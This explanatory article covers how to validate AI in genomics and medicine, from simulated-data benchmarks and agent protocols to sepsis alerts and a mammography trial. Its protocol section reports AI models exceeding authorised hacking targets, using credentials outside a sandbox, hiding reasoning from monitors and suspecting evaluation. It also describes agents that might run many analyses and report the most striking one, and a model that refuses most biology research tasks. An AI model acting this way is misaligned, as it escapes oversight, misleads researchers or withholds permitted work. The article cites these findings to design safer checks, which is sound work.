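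Simulation goes further and generates all the data by computer. Researchers rely on it heavily to study population history, where they have few other labels. A program creates thousands of artificial populations with known sizes, migrations and natural selection. A team trains a model on most of them and tests it on the rest. The model can score very well on this test even if the program simulates evolution inaccurately, because the same program created the training and test populations.

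Estimating the size of an ancient population shows how this can go wrong. In the simplest model of evolution, with a constant population that mates at random, two copies of the genome differ at a proportion of letters

d = 4Nμ

where N is the number of people who have children and μ is the chance that a letter mutates in one generation. In humans d is roughly 0.001. Geneticists long used a mutation rate of about 2.5 per 100 million letters, which gives an N of 10,000. Later studies of parents and children put the rate at about half that, which gives 20,000. A model trained on simulations with the old rate would estimate 10,000 from real DNA, and it would be right about every held-out simulation.

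A mistake in the simulated history can also create false evidence of natural selection. When a helpful variant spreads quickly, the DNA around it spreads too, leaving a stretch where people differ very little. A population crash can leave similar stretches by chance, because the survivors have few ancestors. If the simulated populations never crashed, a model trained on them will treat low diversity as a sign of selection. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of unselected stretches in the simulations, but 10% in a real population that once crashed. Among 20,000 unselected stretches, it would produce 2,000 false discoveries instead of the expected 200.

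Teams can train models on DNA simulated under many different histories and check whether it resembles real DNA. A clear mismatch is good evidence that the simulator is wrong, but a close match is less conclusive because different histories can leave similar patterns.

### Predictions sealed before the experiment

Researchers can compare an AI's predictions with new experimental results, as the CAGI challenges do. A team can do this without a contest if it publishes its predictions, or deposits them with an outside party, before anyone has the results. That way, it can't quietly drop the predictions that turn out wrong.

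The choice of which predictions to test matters because most variants do very little, so an AI could score well by always predicting "no effect". Cases where two methods disagree are more informative. Suppose an AI and an older program make opposite predictions about whether each of 50 variants raises or lowers a gene's activity, and every variant turns out to do one or the other. If the AI is right about 35 and the older program about 15, luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because an AI no better than the older program would do this well only about once in 300 tries. To measure the AI's general accuracy, the team would need to test a random sample instead.

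A new experiment can share a bias with the training data even when the predictions are sealed, so it should measure the effect in a different way. For example, if a model learned from short pieces of DNA in cultured cells, researchers could test its predictions by editing the variant into the cells' own chromosomes.

Some claims about the past can also be tested by predicting data that nobody has collected yet. If a model of ancient migrations implies that people in a certain valley had mostly eastern ancestry 5,000 years ago, its developers can publish that prediction before anyone sequences DNA from bones found there. That DNA would test the model independently of the simulator used to train it.

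### Which checks can reveal a shared error

Repeat runs, agreement between callers and matching results for both strands only show consistency. A false variant caused by missing sequence in the reference genome can pass all three checks, and adding more callers that use the same reference would make it look more certain.

Large families, read counts and the CHM13 cell line can expose that error because each provides information the callers did not use. But these checks are specialised, and a team has to suspect a particular kind of mistake before it knows which to try. A second sequencing technology helps only if the machine or its read length caused the error. Labelling a random sample with a better method can reveal errors that nobody suspected, and so can a sealed prediction if the experiment that tests it doesn't share the training data's bias.

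Both of these are feasible for a list of variants or for a variant's effect in cells. For natural selection thousands of years ago, researchers may have no suitable bones and no experiment they can run. If five AI models trained on the same simulator then all indicate that selection took place, their results together are hardly better evidence than the result from one model.

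## How can an AI agent that runs the whole analysis be checked?

An agent that runs a whole analysis decides which data to keep, which method to use and sometimes which quantity to estimate. Testing on held-out data can expose bad predictions, but often not a bad choice of question or method. To check those choices, researchers need problems with known answers, a record of what the agent did, and people to examine the decisions that affect the result most.

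### A right prediction and a wrong conclusion

Suppose an agent receives the records of 1,000 patients with a genetic disease and has to estimate whether a drug saves lives. Half of the patients have a mild form and half a severe one. Doctors gave the drug mostly to the severe cases:

| Form of the disease | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
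| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All patients | 165 of 500 (33%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

If severity is the only relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, the drug lowers the death rate in both severity groups. But an agent that looks only at the bottom row will conclude that the drug kills people. Held-out data from the same hospitals will seem to confirm this, because about 33% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated patients will have died.

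Each held-out record shows whether a patient died, so it can test a prediction of death, but not whether the same patient would have died with the other treatment. In statistics, the estimand is the quantity a study is meant to estimate, and the estimator is the calculation used to estimate it. Here the estimand was the drug's effect, but the agent's estimator very accurately measured a different quantity.

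Data cleaning can also make a held-out test too easy. If an agent discards the 10% of samples with the strangest measurements and then splits the rest into training and test sets, the test score doesn't measure how well the analysis works on samples like the discarded ones.

### OpenAI's 129 simulated problems

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), OpenAI's set of messy simulated datasets, tests whether agents avoid such mistakes. It has 129 problems from genetics and neighbouring fields. Each has 3 to 13 decision points (median 6), which are choices where a plausible mistake leads to a clearly different answer. An agent passes only if every number it reports is within a set distance of the answer key.

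Li and Ho simulate the data because real data often allow several defensible analyses. If an agent had a 20% chance at each of six steps of making a reasonable choice the designers hadn't considered, only 26% (0.8⁶) of faultless analyses would match the answer key. In GeneBench-Pro, the designers check that all reasonable cutoffs lead to the same result and that plausible but wrong methods give a clearly different one.

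The answer key contains the result that the data can support, which isn't always the value set in the simulator. If a simulator gives each person a 10% chance of carrying a variant, and 112 of 1,000 simulated people happen to carry it, the best estimate from the data is 11.2%. Marking that answer wrong would penalise a correct analysis for chance variation in the simulated data.

The designers also made mistakes. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, and the designers withdrew two because of fatal flaws. In a problem on genetic correlation, the answer key came from code that implemented the standard method incorrectly, so an agent that used the method correctly could have failed. In a problem on assortative mating, a faulty formula in the simulator made the correlation between parents' and children's scores too low. In a problem on ancestry, the grading didn't allow for a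 reasonable way of handling uncertainty.

The designers corrected these, but 47 of the 129 problems had no outside review. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in June 2026, passed 34.1% of attempts on those 47 and 25.7% on the reviewed ones. The margins of error overlap, and the designers didn't pick the reviewed problems at random. Still, these results give no sign that wrong answer keys among the unreviewed problems are lowering scores.

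### Scores and repeated failures

Across all 129 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of attempts, with a 95% interval from 22.5% to 35.1%. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, passed 4.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released in September, scored 37.1%, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%. Because Sol's score differs from the June figure of 28.7%, the two sets of results probably used different settings or versions of the test, so 37.1% is best compared only with 32.3%.

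In June OpenAI suggested that models might get nearly full marks on the benchmark by the end of the year. A gain of about five points in three months is much slower than that would require. The September comparison also leaves out Anthropic's Claude Fable models, because they refuse most of the questions.

GPT-5.6 Sol tends to fail the same problems repeatedly. Li and Ho ran it about ten times on each problem, and it never solved 45.7% of them. If every attempt had the average 28.7% chance of success, only about 3% of problems would go unsolved in ten tries. Taking the most common answer from several runs would not have solved any of the problems that Sol never solved.

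### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Li and Ho read the models' accounts of their own work and found that agents often notice a fault in the data but don't change the analysis enough to deal with it. In one problem, the agent has to work out how a variant affects the amount of a protein, using laboratory measurements of six fragments of that protein. The variant interferes with the measurement of two of the fragments. GPT-5.5 removed some faulty instrument runs, then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol compared how each fragment responded to the variant and dropped the two that disagreed with the rest.

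The difference can change the conclusion. Suppose the four good fragments show a 10% rise in the protein and the two bad ones show a 20% fall. The average change across all six is zero, so the agent would report that the variant has no effect. Held-out samples would also give zero, because the same two fragments give misleading readings in every sample.

A second problem resembles the drug example, except that treatment and illness affect each other over time. Doctors start treatment in response to a changing blood measurement, and the treatment then changes later measurements. GPT-5.5 adjusted for how ill patients were at the start. Sol used a more suitable method that also accounted for how likely each patient was to begin treatment given the latest measurement.

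Li and Ho selected these excerpts, and a model's account of its work may be incomplete, so the excerpts illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is. Lex Flagel, one of the outside reviewers and director of data science at the genomics company Gencove, similarly told OpenAI that most of the agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data and weren't cautious enough about them.

### The DRX1 carrier test

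Li and Ho's worked example uses an invented disease gene, DRX1. A child can have the disease only if both parents are carriers, and then the chance is one in four. The agent must estimate the risk for a couple in which one person has African ancestry and a negative carrier test, and the other is chosen at random from a list of potential partners. It receives five tables: the screened adults, the potential partners, controls that show how well the test works, a description of what the test looks for, and the raw measurements.

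The agent first has to work out who tested positive. One faulty form of the gene is missing a stretch of DNA, and a similar stretch elsewhere in the genome can give a misleading signal. Some markers are also inherited together on the same chromosome copy, so two markers can indicate only one faulty copy of the gene.

Next the agent has to estimate how many carriers the test misses. In the controls, the test detects the missing stretch less reliably in people with African ancestry. Suppose it detects 65% of carriers in that group and 90% of carriers overall, with no false positives, and that 6.5% of the screened adults with African ancestry test positive. (These figures are invented.) Then 10% of these adults are carriers (6.5/0.65), including 3.5% whom the test missed. Since 93.5% tested negative, a person with a negative result has a 3.7% chance of being a carrier (3.5/93.5).

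An agent that uses the overall detection rate will calculate that 7.2% are carriers and that the test missed 0.7%. It will put the remaining risk at 0.8%, about a fifth of the true figure.

Now suppose the agent checks its work by splitting the screening roster in half at random. About 6.5% of each half will test positive, so the agent will estimate a risk of about 0.8% from each. The two estimates will agree because the agent used the same wrong detection rate for both.

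Splitting the controls at random wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since the test would still detect 90% of carriers overall in the held-out controls. To find it, the agent has to compare detection rates across ancestry groups, which a standard held-out test doesn't prompt it to do.

The last step is to estimate how common carriers are among the potential partners, only some of whom have taken the test. Suppose a list has 500 people from a group where 10% are carriers and 500 from a group where 40% are. If a clinic has tested 400 of the first group and 100 of the second, 16% of the tested people will be carriers, compared with 25% of the whole list. If the tested people are split randomly in half, each half will also give about 16%. An agent can correct the estimate by weighting each group by its share of the list.

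In Li and Ho's simulated data, the correct risk of being a carrier after a negative test is 0.0396, and the correct risk for the couple is 0.00277, or about 1 in 360. Dividing the couple's risk by the carrier risk and multiplying by four gives the share of potential partners who are carriers, about 28%.

### Real data with answers on record

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses real datasets. Experts wrote 99 questions whose answers come from an experiment or from records about the samples. For some questions, an agent must identify the virus that infected a patient, when a separate laboratory test has already identified it. For others, it must find which gene a laboratory switched off, or which two samples came from a third person's parents. Agents can use any method and are graded only on their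 final answers.

Up to five experts attempted each question in Anthropic's bioinformatics benchmark. Each of 76 questions was solved by at least one expert, and no expert solved the other 23. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in that comparison, scored 82.6% on the 76 solved questions and 29.6% on the 23 unsolved ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. A different panel of experts might have solved some of those 23.

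Anthropic ran each question five times, and Claude Mythos Preview analysed how often the successes recurred. Among the questions that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved at least once, these are the shares it solved rarely and reliably:

| Questions | Solved in only 1 or 2 of 5 attempts | Solved in at least 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one expert | 9% | 86% |
| Solved by no expert | 44% | 44% |

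The second row is based on very few questions. The group has only 23 questions and the average score was 23.5%, so 44% must mean four questions out of nine. The direction of the shift is plausible, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted the same way, from 9% to 56%.

A correct answer that appears in only one of five attempts is of little use to a researcher who doesn't already know it. If the four wrong answers all differ, the researcher can at least see that the agent is unreliable, but if they match, the wrong answer will look well supported. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, when unsure, often tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on. This is sensible, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that the methods share.

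Newer models score higher. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), updated on 5 November, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 81.1%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol at 79.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.3%. Each score is the average of three full runs. Judging by the published counts of wrong answers, each run had 90 questions, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only four more answers right than GPT-6.1 Sol out of 270. These scores combine easy and hard questions, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's separate figures.

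Vals AI also found that models gave confident wrong answers far more often than they admitted uncertainty. An agent's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which of its results need checking.

### Simulated or real data?

GPT-6 Astra scored 79% on the real data and 37% on the simulated data. These scores don't show that real data are easier to analyse, because the questions are so different. An agent can often identify an organ from several independent clues, so one wrong clue doesn't matter, but it gets a carrier risk right only if every earlier step is right.

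Researchers usually know which organ a sample came from, so they seldom need an AI to name it. They more often want a quantity that nobody has measured, such as the effect of a variant on a disease, and real datasets have no recorded answer for it. The kind of answer GeneBench-Pro requires is closer to what researchers want. But as Li and Ho acknowledge, it doesn't reproduce the missing documentation, the scale or the irregularities of real studies. A simulator also contains only the problems its designers thought of.

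As with DNA language models, an agent may have seen the real test data in training. Anthropic credits some of Claude's successes on the hard questions to knowledge from a vast number of papers. If one of those papers describes the test samples, the agent may be remembering the answer.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by adding a known effect to real data. For example, they can take real people's DNA and simulate a trait that depends on 50 chosen variants. The DNA keeps its family relationships and regional patterns, and the researchers know which variants matter. CompBioBench, a set of 100 tasks from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, uses synthetic or altered data and real datasets with labels removed or scrambled. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% on it overall and 69% on the hardest questions. Adding effects to a project's own data seems the best way to check an agent on that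 project, although it can't reveal faults that don't affect whether the agent finds the added effect.

### Checking an agent that is better than the experts

Because the answers were on record, Anthropic could grade responses to the 23 questions that its experts failed to solve. Without a recorded answer, experts have to judge an analysis that they might not have been able to do themselves. Sometimes this is easy, because people can confirm an answer they would never have found. Anthropic relied on this when it required each question's author to show that the signal was in the data. But it still can't be certain whether the questions that no human or model has solved are impossible or just very hard.

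Checking an agent's analysis by redoing it can also take a long time. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical GeneBench-Pro problem, while an agent's attempt costs a few dollars. A laboratory could easily produce far more analyses than its staff could redo.

A proposal from 2025 makes use of specialists who don't know the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question asks which of five organs a sample came from, and each of five specialists can recognise only one organ. Researchers send every question to one specialist at random. When the heart specialist replies that a sample is not from the heart, this rules out one of the four wrong answers, and each of the four was equally likely to be the one ruled out. If the AI's answer is wrong, it will match the ruled-out organ a quarter of the time. If it is right, it never will. With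 K possible answers,

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)w

where w is the share of these questions on which the AI chose the ruled-out answer. If it did so on 20 of 400 questions, w is 5% and the AI's accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 if the researchers had the full answer to all 400. Each ruled-out answer is worth about a fifth of a full one here, which is still a bargain if nobody can supply full ones.

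The formula requires a list of possible answers, specialists who are right about what they rule out, and a random choice of specialist. A carrier risk of 0.0396 doesn't come from a list, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Specialists could still rule out individual steps in the DRX1 analysis. A laboratory scientist might reject the signal from the similar stretch of DNA, and a statistician might reject the use of tested partners only. Their approval wouldn't prove the result correct, since an error could be in a step none of them understands.

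### A protocol for a real project

The team should start by writing down the estimand and setting some data aside on a machine the agent can't reach. A written instruction not to open a file is weaker protection. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic ran a similar test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks required breaking out. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both tests tempted the models to break the rules, so the rates in ordinary DNA analysis are probably much lower, but a separate machine costs little.

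The sealed data should differ from the rest in whatever way matters for the result, such as coming from another hospital. For a carrier test, the sealed data should include controls from every ancestry group, and the team should score each group separately.

The agent can explore the open data freely before fixing its plan. A plan fixed on the first day would prevent it from responding to faults it finds, and responding to faults is much of what GeneBench-Pro tests. When it has finished exploring, the agent submits its final code and a list of its decisions. After that nobody changes the plan, and the team runs the code once on the sealed data. If the result is disappointing and the agent tries again, the team needs fresh sealed data.

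The computer system, not the agent, should log every analysis. Six decisions with two reasonable options each allow 64 different analyses, and an agent can run them all in an afternoon and report the one with the most striking result. Readers need to know how many it tried because the best of many results can look good by chance, as it can when a team tests many coin-flipping classifiers. The log should contain the commands and intermediate results as well as the agent's explanations. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring.

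The log should also record which model did the work. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and that a different model, Opus 5, responds to the blocked ones. A laboratory could therefore test one model and get its results from another.

For the rerun, someone else should first run the submitted code on the raw data. This catches missing files and results edited by hand, but it doesn't test the agent's decisions. A second analyst, or an agent built on a different model, should then analyze the raw data without seeing the first answer. If the two analyses disagree, the logs will help show where they diverged. If they agree, both may still contain the same mistake, as could happen if two agents estimated the overall detection rate in the DRX1 problem.

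The team can look for such mistakes by changing one decision at a time and rerunning the analysis. With 13 decisions, this takes at least 13 more runs, which is little work for an agent. In the DRX1 example, switching from the overall detection rate to separate rates for each ancestry raises the estimated risk nearly fivefold, so an expert with only an hour should spend it on that decision. This method tests only the alternatives that someone thinks to try.

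Finally, the team can mix in datasets with known effects without telling the agent which ones they are. If the agent recovers the effect in 18 of 20, its success rate on similar problems is probably between 68% and 99%. However, the agent may guess that it is being tested. GeneBench-Pro's prompts describe the simulated data as coming from a real experiment. Even so, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's newest models voice suspicion of being evaluated more often than its other recent models do, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. To give the agent fewer clues, the team can add the known effects to the project's own files, in the same format as the real data.

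## How does this compare with checking AI in medicine and other fields?

Medicine has a longer series of checks than genomics usually does. After a model passes a held-out test, researchers can try it on patients from other hospitals, then on new patients, and finally in a trial that measures whether using the model improves patients' health. Genomic predictions that guide treatment can go through the same checks. A trial can't settle claims about ancestry, evolution or the cause of one person's disease, because those claims are about past events and a trial compares groups of future patients.

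The full sequence has five steps, and each can expose an error that the one before it can't:

1. A test on held-out patients exposes overfitting, which the training score hides.
2. External validation, on patients from other places, times or groups, exposes a model that depends on the habits of one hospital or study.
3. Prospective use, in which the model makes predictions about current patients before anyone knows the outcome, exposes practical failures, such as inputs that arrive too late.
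4. A randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to care with or without the AI, exposes accurate predictions that don't help anyone.
5. Monitoring after approval exposes changes since the trial, such as different patients or new treatments.

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a popular target for prediction. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* reviewed 235 models from 84 studies, and only a limited number had gone through rigorous external validation.

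Medical researchers also make mistakes when testing AI on held-out data. Ellis and Patel, in *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines, Data Leakage*, used blood proteins measured in UK Biobank to predict 607 disease outcomes. Leakage, for example from normalising all the data before splitting them, raised the average AUROC by 5% to 30%. For most outcomes, adding the proteins to age, sex and education, which a doctor can simply ask about, improved the average AUROC by no more than 10%.

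### Schizophrenia drugs in five trials

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, measured what happens between the first step and the second. They had data on 1,513 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Their models used 217 variables measured at the start of each trial, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient would meet the standard criteria for remission four weeks later.

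The score was balanced accuracy, on which guessing gives 0.50. It is the average of sensitivity (here, the share of remissions the model predicts) and specificity (the share of patients without remission whom it correctly identifies).

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Results significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The training patients | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
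| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 is overfitting. A held-out test within one trial can't reveal the further fall to 0.54. Training on four trials at once didn't help, although it gave the models data from more than 1,000 patients.

Chekroud and colleagues describe the models as highly accurate within their own trials, but only the score of 0.72, measured on the training patients, fits that description. The held-out score was already poor. The study is therefore good evidence that these models don't transfer, but weaker evidence that a model with an excellent held-out score would fail too.

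Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The trials recruited different kinds of patients, including teenagers, older adults and people in their first episode of illness. The data may have lacked important factors, such as patients' social circumstances. Finally, some influences don't vary within a trial. If every patient gets the same weekly visits from a nurse, a model trained on that trial can't learn what happens without the visits. All five trials came from large drug companies with similar methods, so ordinary clinics would probably differ from one another more than these trials did.

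### Epic's sepsis alerts

Epic Systems sells software that many US hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and others published an external validation with much worse results. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, caught 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity), and was right about 12% of the patients it flagged (its precision). The meta-analysis later combined three studies with 922,754 patients and got an AUROC of 0.65. Results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 between hospitals, according to *Patient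 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

One likely cause was leakage. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order comes too late to be much use.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital adjusts using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each system switched it on. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time, the model performed about as well as or better than it had in Epic's own tests, which gave 0.83 to 0.86.

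Prospective use also revealed problems that the AUROC does not show. Wong and colleagues set the cutoff at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, that cutoff was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. At these cutoffs, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Without a rule to silence repeats, staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

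The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. The study left out the 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan who met the criteria within that hour but had no blood count yet. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

Once an AI is in use, it can influence the labels researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to do both. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. But the old version had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals, so this comparison can't rule out an effect that both versions had.

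A helpful alert can distort the labels in the other direction, making the model look less accurate because treatment prevented the sepsis it predicted. Suppose the model flags 200 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, giving a precision of 25%. If the alerts lead to treatment that prevents 20 of those cases, only 30 of the flagged patients develop sepsis, and the measured precision falls to 15%. Wong and colleagues write that there is no standard solution for a model's effects on doctors' behaviour.

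Monitoring can at least detect sudden changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. If a hospital postpones routine operations, its remaining patients are sicker on average, so a larger share may trigger alerts even though the model is the same. Someone also has to act on what monitoring finds. In August 2025, four years after the critical validation, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

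None of these studies measured whether the alerts save lives. Wong and colleagues had no comparable group of patients without alerts. Even an accurate alert doesn't help a patient if staff ignore it or were about to start treatment anyway.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

A randomised trial provides that missing comparison. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to Sweden's standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and it helped them spot suspicious areas.

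A test on old mammograms could measure how well the AI detects cancers already on record, but not how radiologists would work with its help. They might catch more cancers, or they might stop looking carefully at images that the AI rates as low-risk.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the standard one. It passed narrowly, because the upper limit of the confidence interval was 18% higher. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish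 that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is much stronger evidence than a held-out score because it comes from ordinary screening, with women randomly assigned to be screened with or without AI. But it applies to only one AI system in one country's screening programme. The trial also took nearly five years, from the first woman joining in April 2021 to the results in January 2026, and developers could have replaced the software several times in that period.

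### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work on a diagnosis together, has had impressive results without reaching the third step. Microsoft's study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The system started with a patient's first complaint, asked questions, ordered tests and then gave a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports these results:

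| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The doctors could consult reference works but worked alone. The comparison didn't include the specialists or teams who usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. UA.News also reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% of the hard cases right. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the underlying language model rather than from Microsoft's way of organising the agents.

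*Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that another AI agent took the patient's place and looked up the answers in existing records. Those records contain what an earlier doctor thought worth asking and writing down, so the test didn't include patients who forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or describe the pain differently the second time. The emergency cases also leave out people whom doctors sent home, so the study can't measure how often the system would suspect a serious illness in someone with a minor one.

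Microsoft plans to try the system at a Boston hospital, where consenting patients will use it alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This would test the system prospectively, but with the doctors' decisions as the reference labels. If the doctors were right only as often as the generalists in the simulated emergency cases, a perfect system would agree with them less than half the time. Diagnoses made later, once the illness has become clear, would be better labels. Google has already tested a system called AMIE during real urgent-care visits while doctors watched, according to Inc. Russia.

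### When medicine lacks the right answer

Medicine has no agreed answer for some diagnoses. In the schizophrenia trials, the same measurements show that 54% of patients improved if their symptom score had to fall by a quarter, 20% if it had to fall by half, and 34% by the remission criteria. Chekroud and colleagues repeated their analysis with the other definitions and found the same pattern, so their conclusion doesn't depend on which one is right. Sepsis has a similar problem, because the criteria that researchers apply automatically to hospital records don't always match the judgement of doctors who review each case.

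Screening can also lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The label "cancer" is correct, but the patient gets treatment they didn't need, and nobody can find out what would have happened without it.

In the Swedish trial, sensitivity was the share of all known cancers that screening found. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates imply that screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that there were roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the groups were randomized, they should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. Some of the gap between 76 and 11 may be due to chance, but the rest must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light later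 or never.

Finding the extra cancers early could save lives if most of them would have become apparent later, but if most never would have, the higher sensitivity is partly a measure of harm. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which makes the first possibility more likely. Longer follow-up could settle the question, because if the extra cancers were going to appear anyway, finding them early should mean fewer cancers are diagnosed in later years.

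Verification bias arises when people get the definitive test only if the test under study is positive. Suppose an AI screens 10,000 people for a cancer that 200 of them have. It flags 120 of those 200, and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 others, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors take a biopsy from everyone it flags, but from only one in 20 of the rest:

| Group | Have the cancer | Don't have it |
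|---|---|---|
| Flagged, biopsy | 120 | 980 |
| Not flagged, biopsy | 4 | 441 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 76 | 8,379 |

Researchers who use only the biopsy results see the first two rows. They know of 124 cancers, of which the AI flagged 120, so its sensitivity seems to be 97% and its specificity only 31% (441 of 1,421). If they instead count everyone without a biopsy as healthy, the specificity returns to 90% and the sensitivity stays at 97%. The AI then looks excellent by both measures, even though it misses two cancers in five. The labels in the sepsis study carry a similar risk, because patients counted as not having sepsis if nobody tested or treated their infection.

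If doctors choose the unflagged people for biopsy at random, each person chosen represents 20 unflagged people. The four cancers then represent 80, and the estimated sensitivity is 120/200, or 60%, which is correct. But an estimate based on four cancers is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 85%. If doctors mostly choose people with symptoms, the correction will overestimate the number of missed cancers.

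Following everyone for long enough avoids most of the problem. The Swedish trial did this by counting interval cancers. A genomics laboratory that rechecks only the variants its caller reports has the same bias.

### Genomic claims that a trial can test

A trial is a good way to test any claim that using a genetic result will improve treatment. Suppose 10% of patients carry a variant that makes a common drug dangerous. The drug seriously harms 20% of carriers and 4% of other patients, while an alternative harms 4% of both. If an AI identifies the carriers perfectly and they get the alternative, the overall rate of harm falls from 5.6% to 4%. A trial would need about 2,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

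Researchers could instead run a smaller trial, testing everyone's DNA first and randomising only the carriers. They would need about 61 carriers in each group, whom they could find by testing about 1,200 people. Unlike the larger trial, this one would exclude carriers whom the AI misses, so it couldn't measure the harm they suffer.

Success in either trial would show that acting on the result helps patients. It wouldn't prove that the variant itself makes the drug dangerous, since a neighbouring variant might be responsible. This hardly matters for choosing a drug, or for a polygenic score used only for prediction.

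Most variants that cause severe disease are too rare to test each one in its own trial. Researchers could instead randomise patients to AI-assisted or ordinary interpretation of their genomes, which would test the AI's variant classification across thousands of variants at once. The outcome would have to be something like survival or time in hospital, because counting diagnoses would favour an AI that gave every patient a diagnosis, even if many were wrong.

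Such a trial still can't establish the cause of one person's disease. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover after a treatment aimed at the suspected gene, and 40 of 100 recover without it. If the treatment never prevents a recovery, about 40 of the 60 would have recovered anyway, and nobody can tell which ones.

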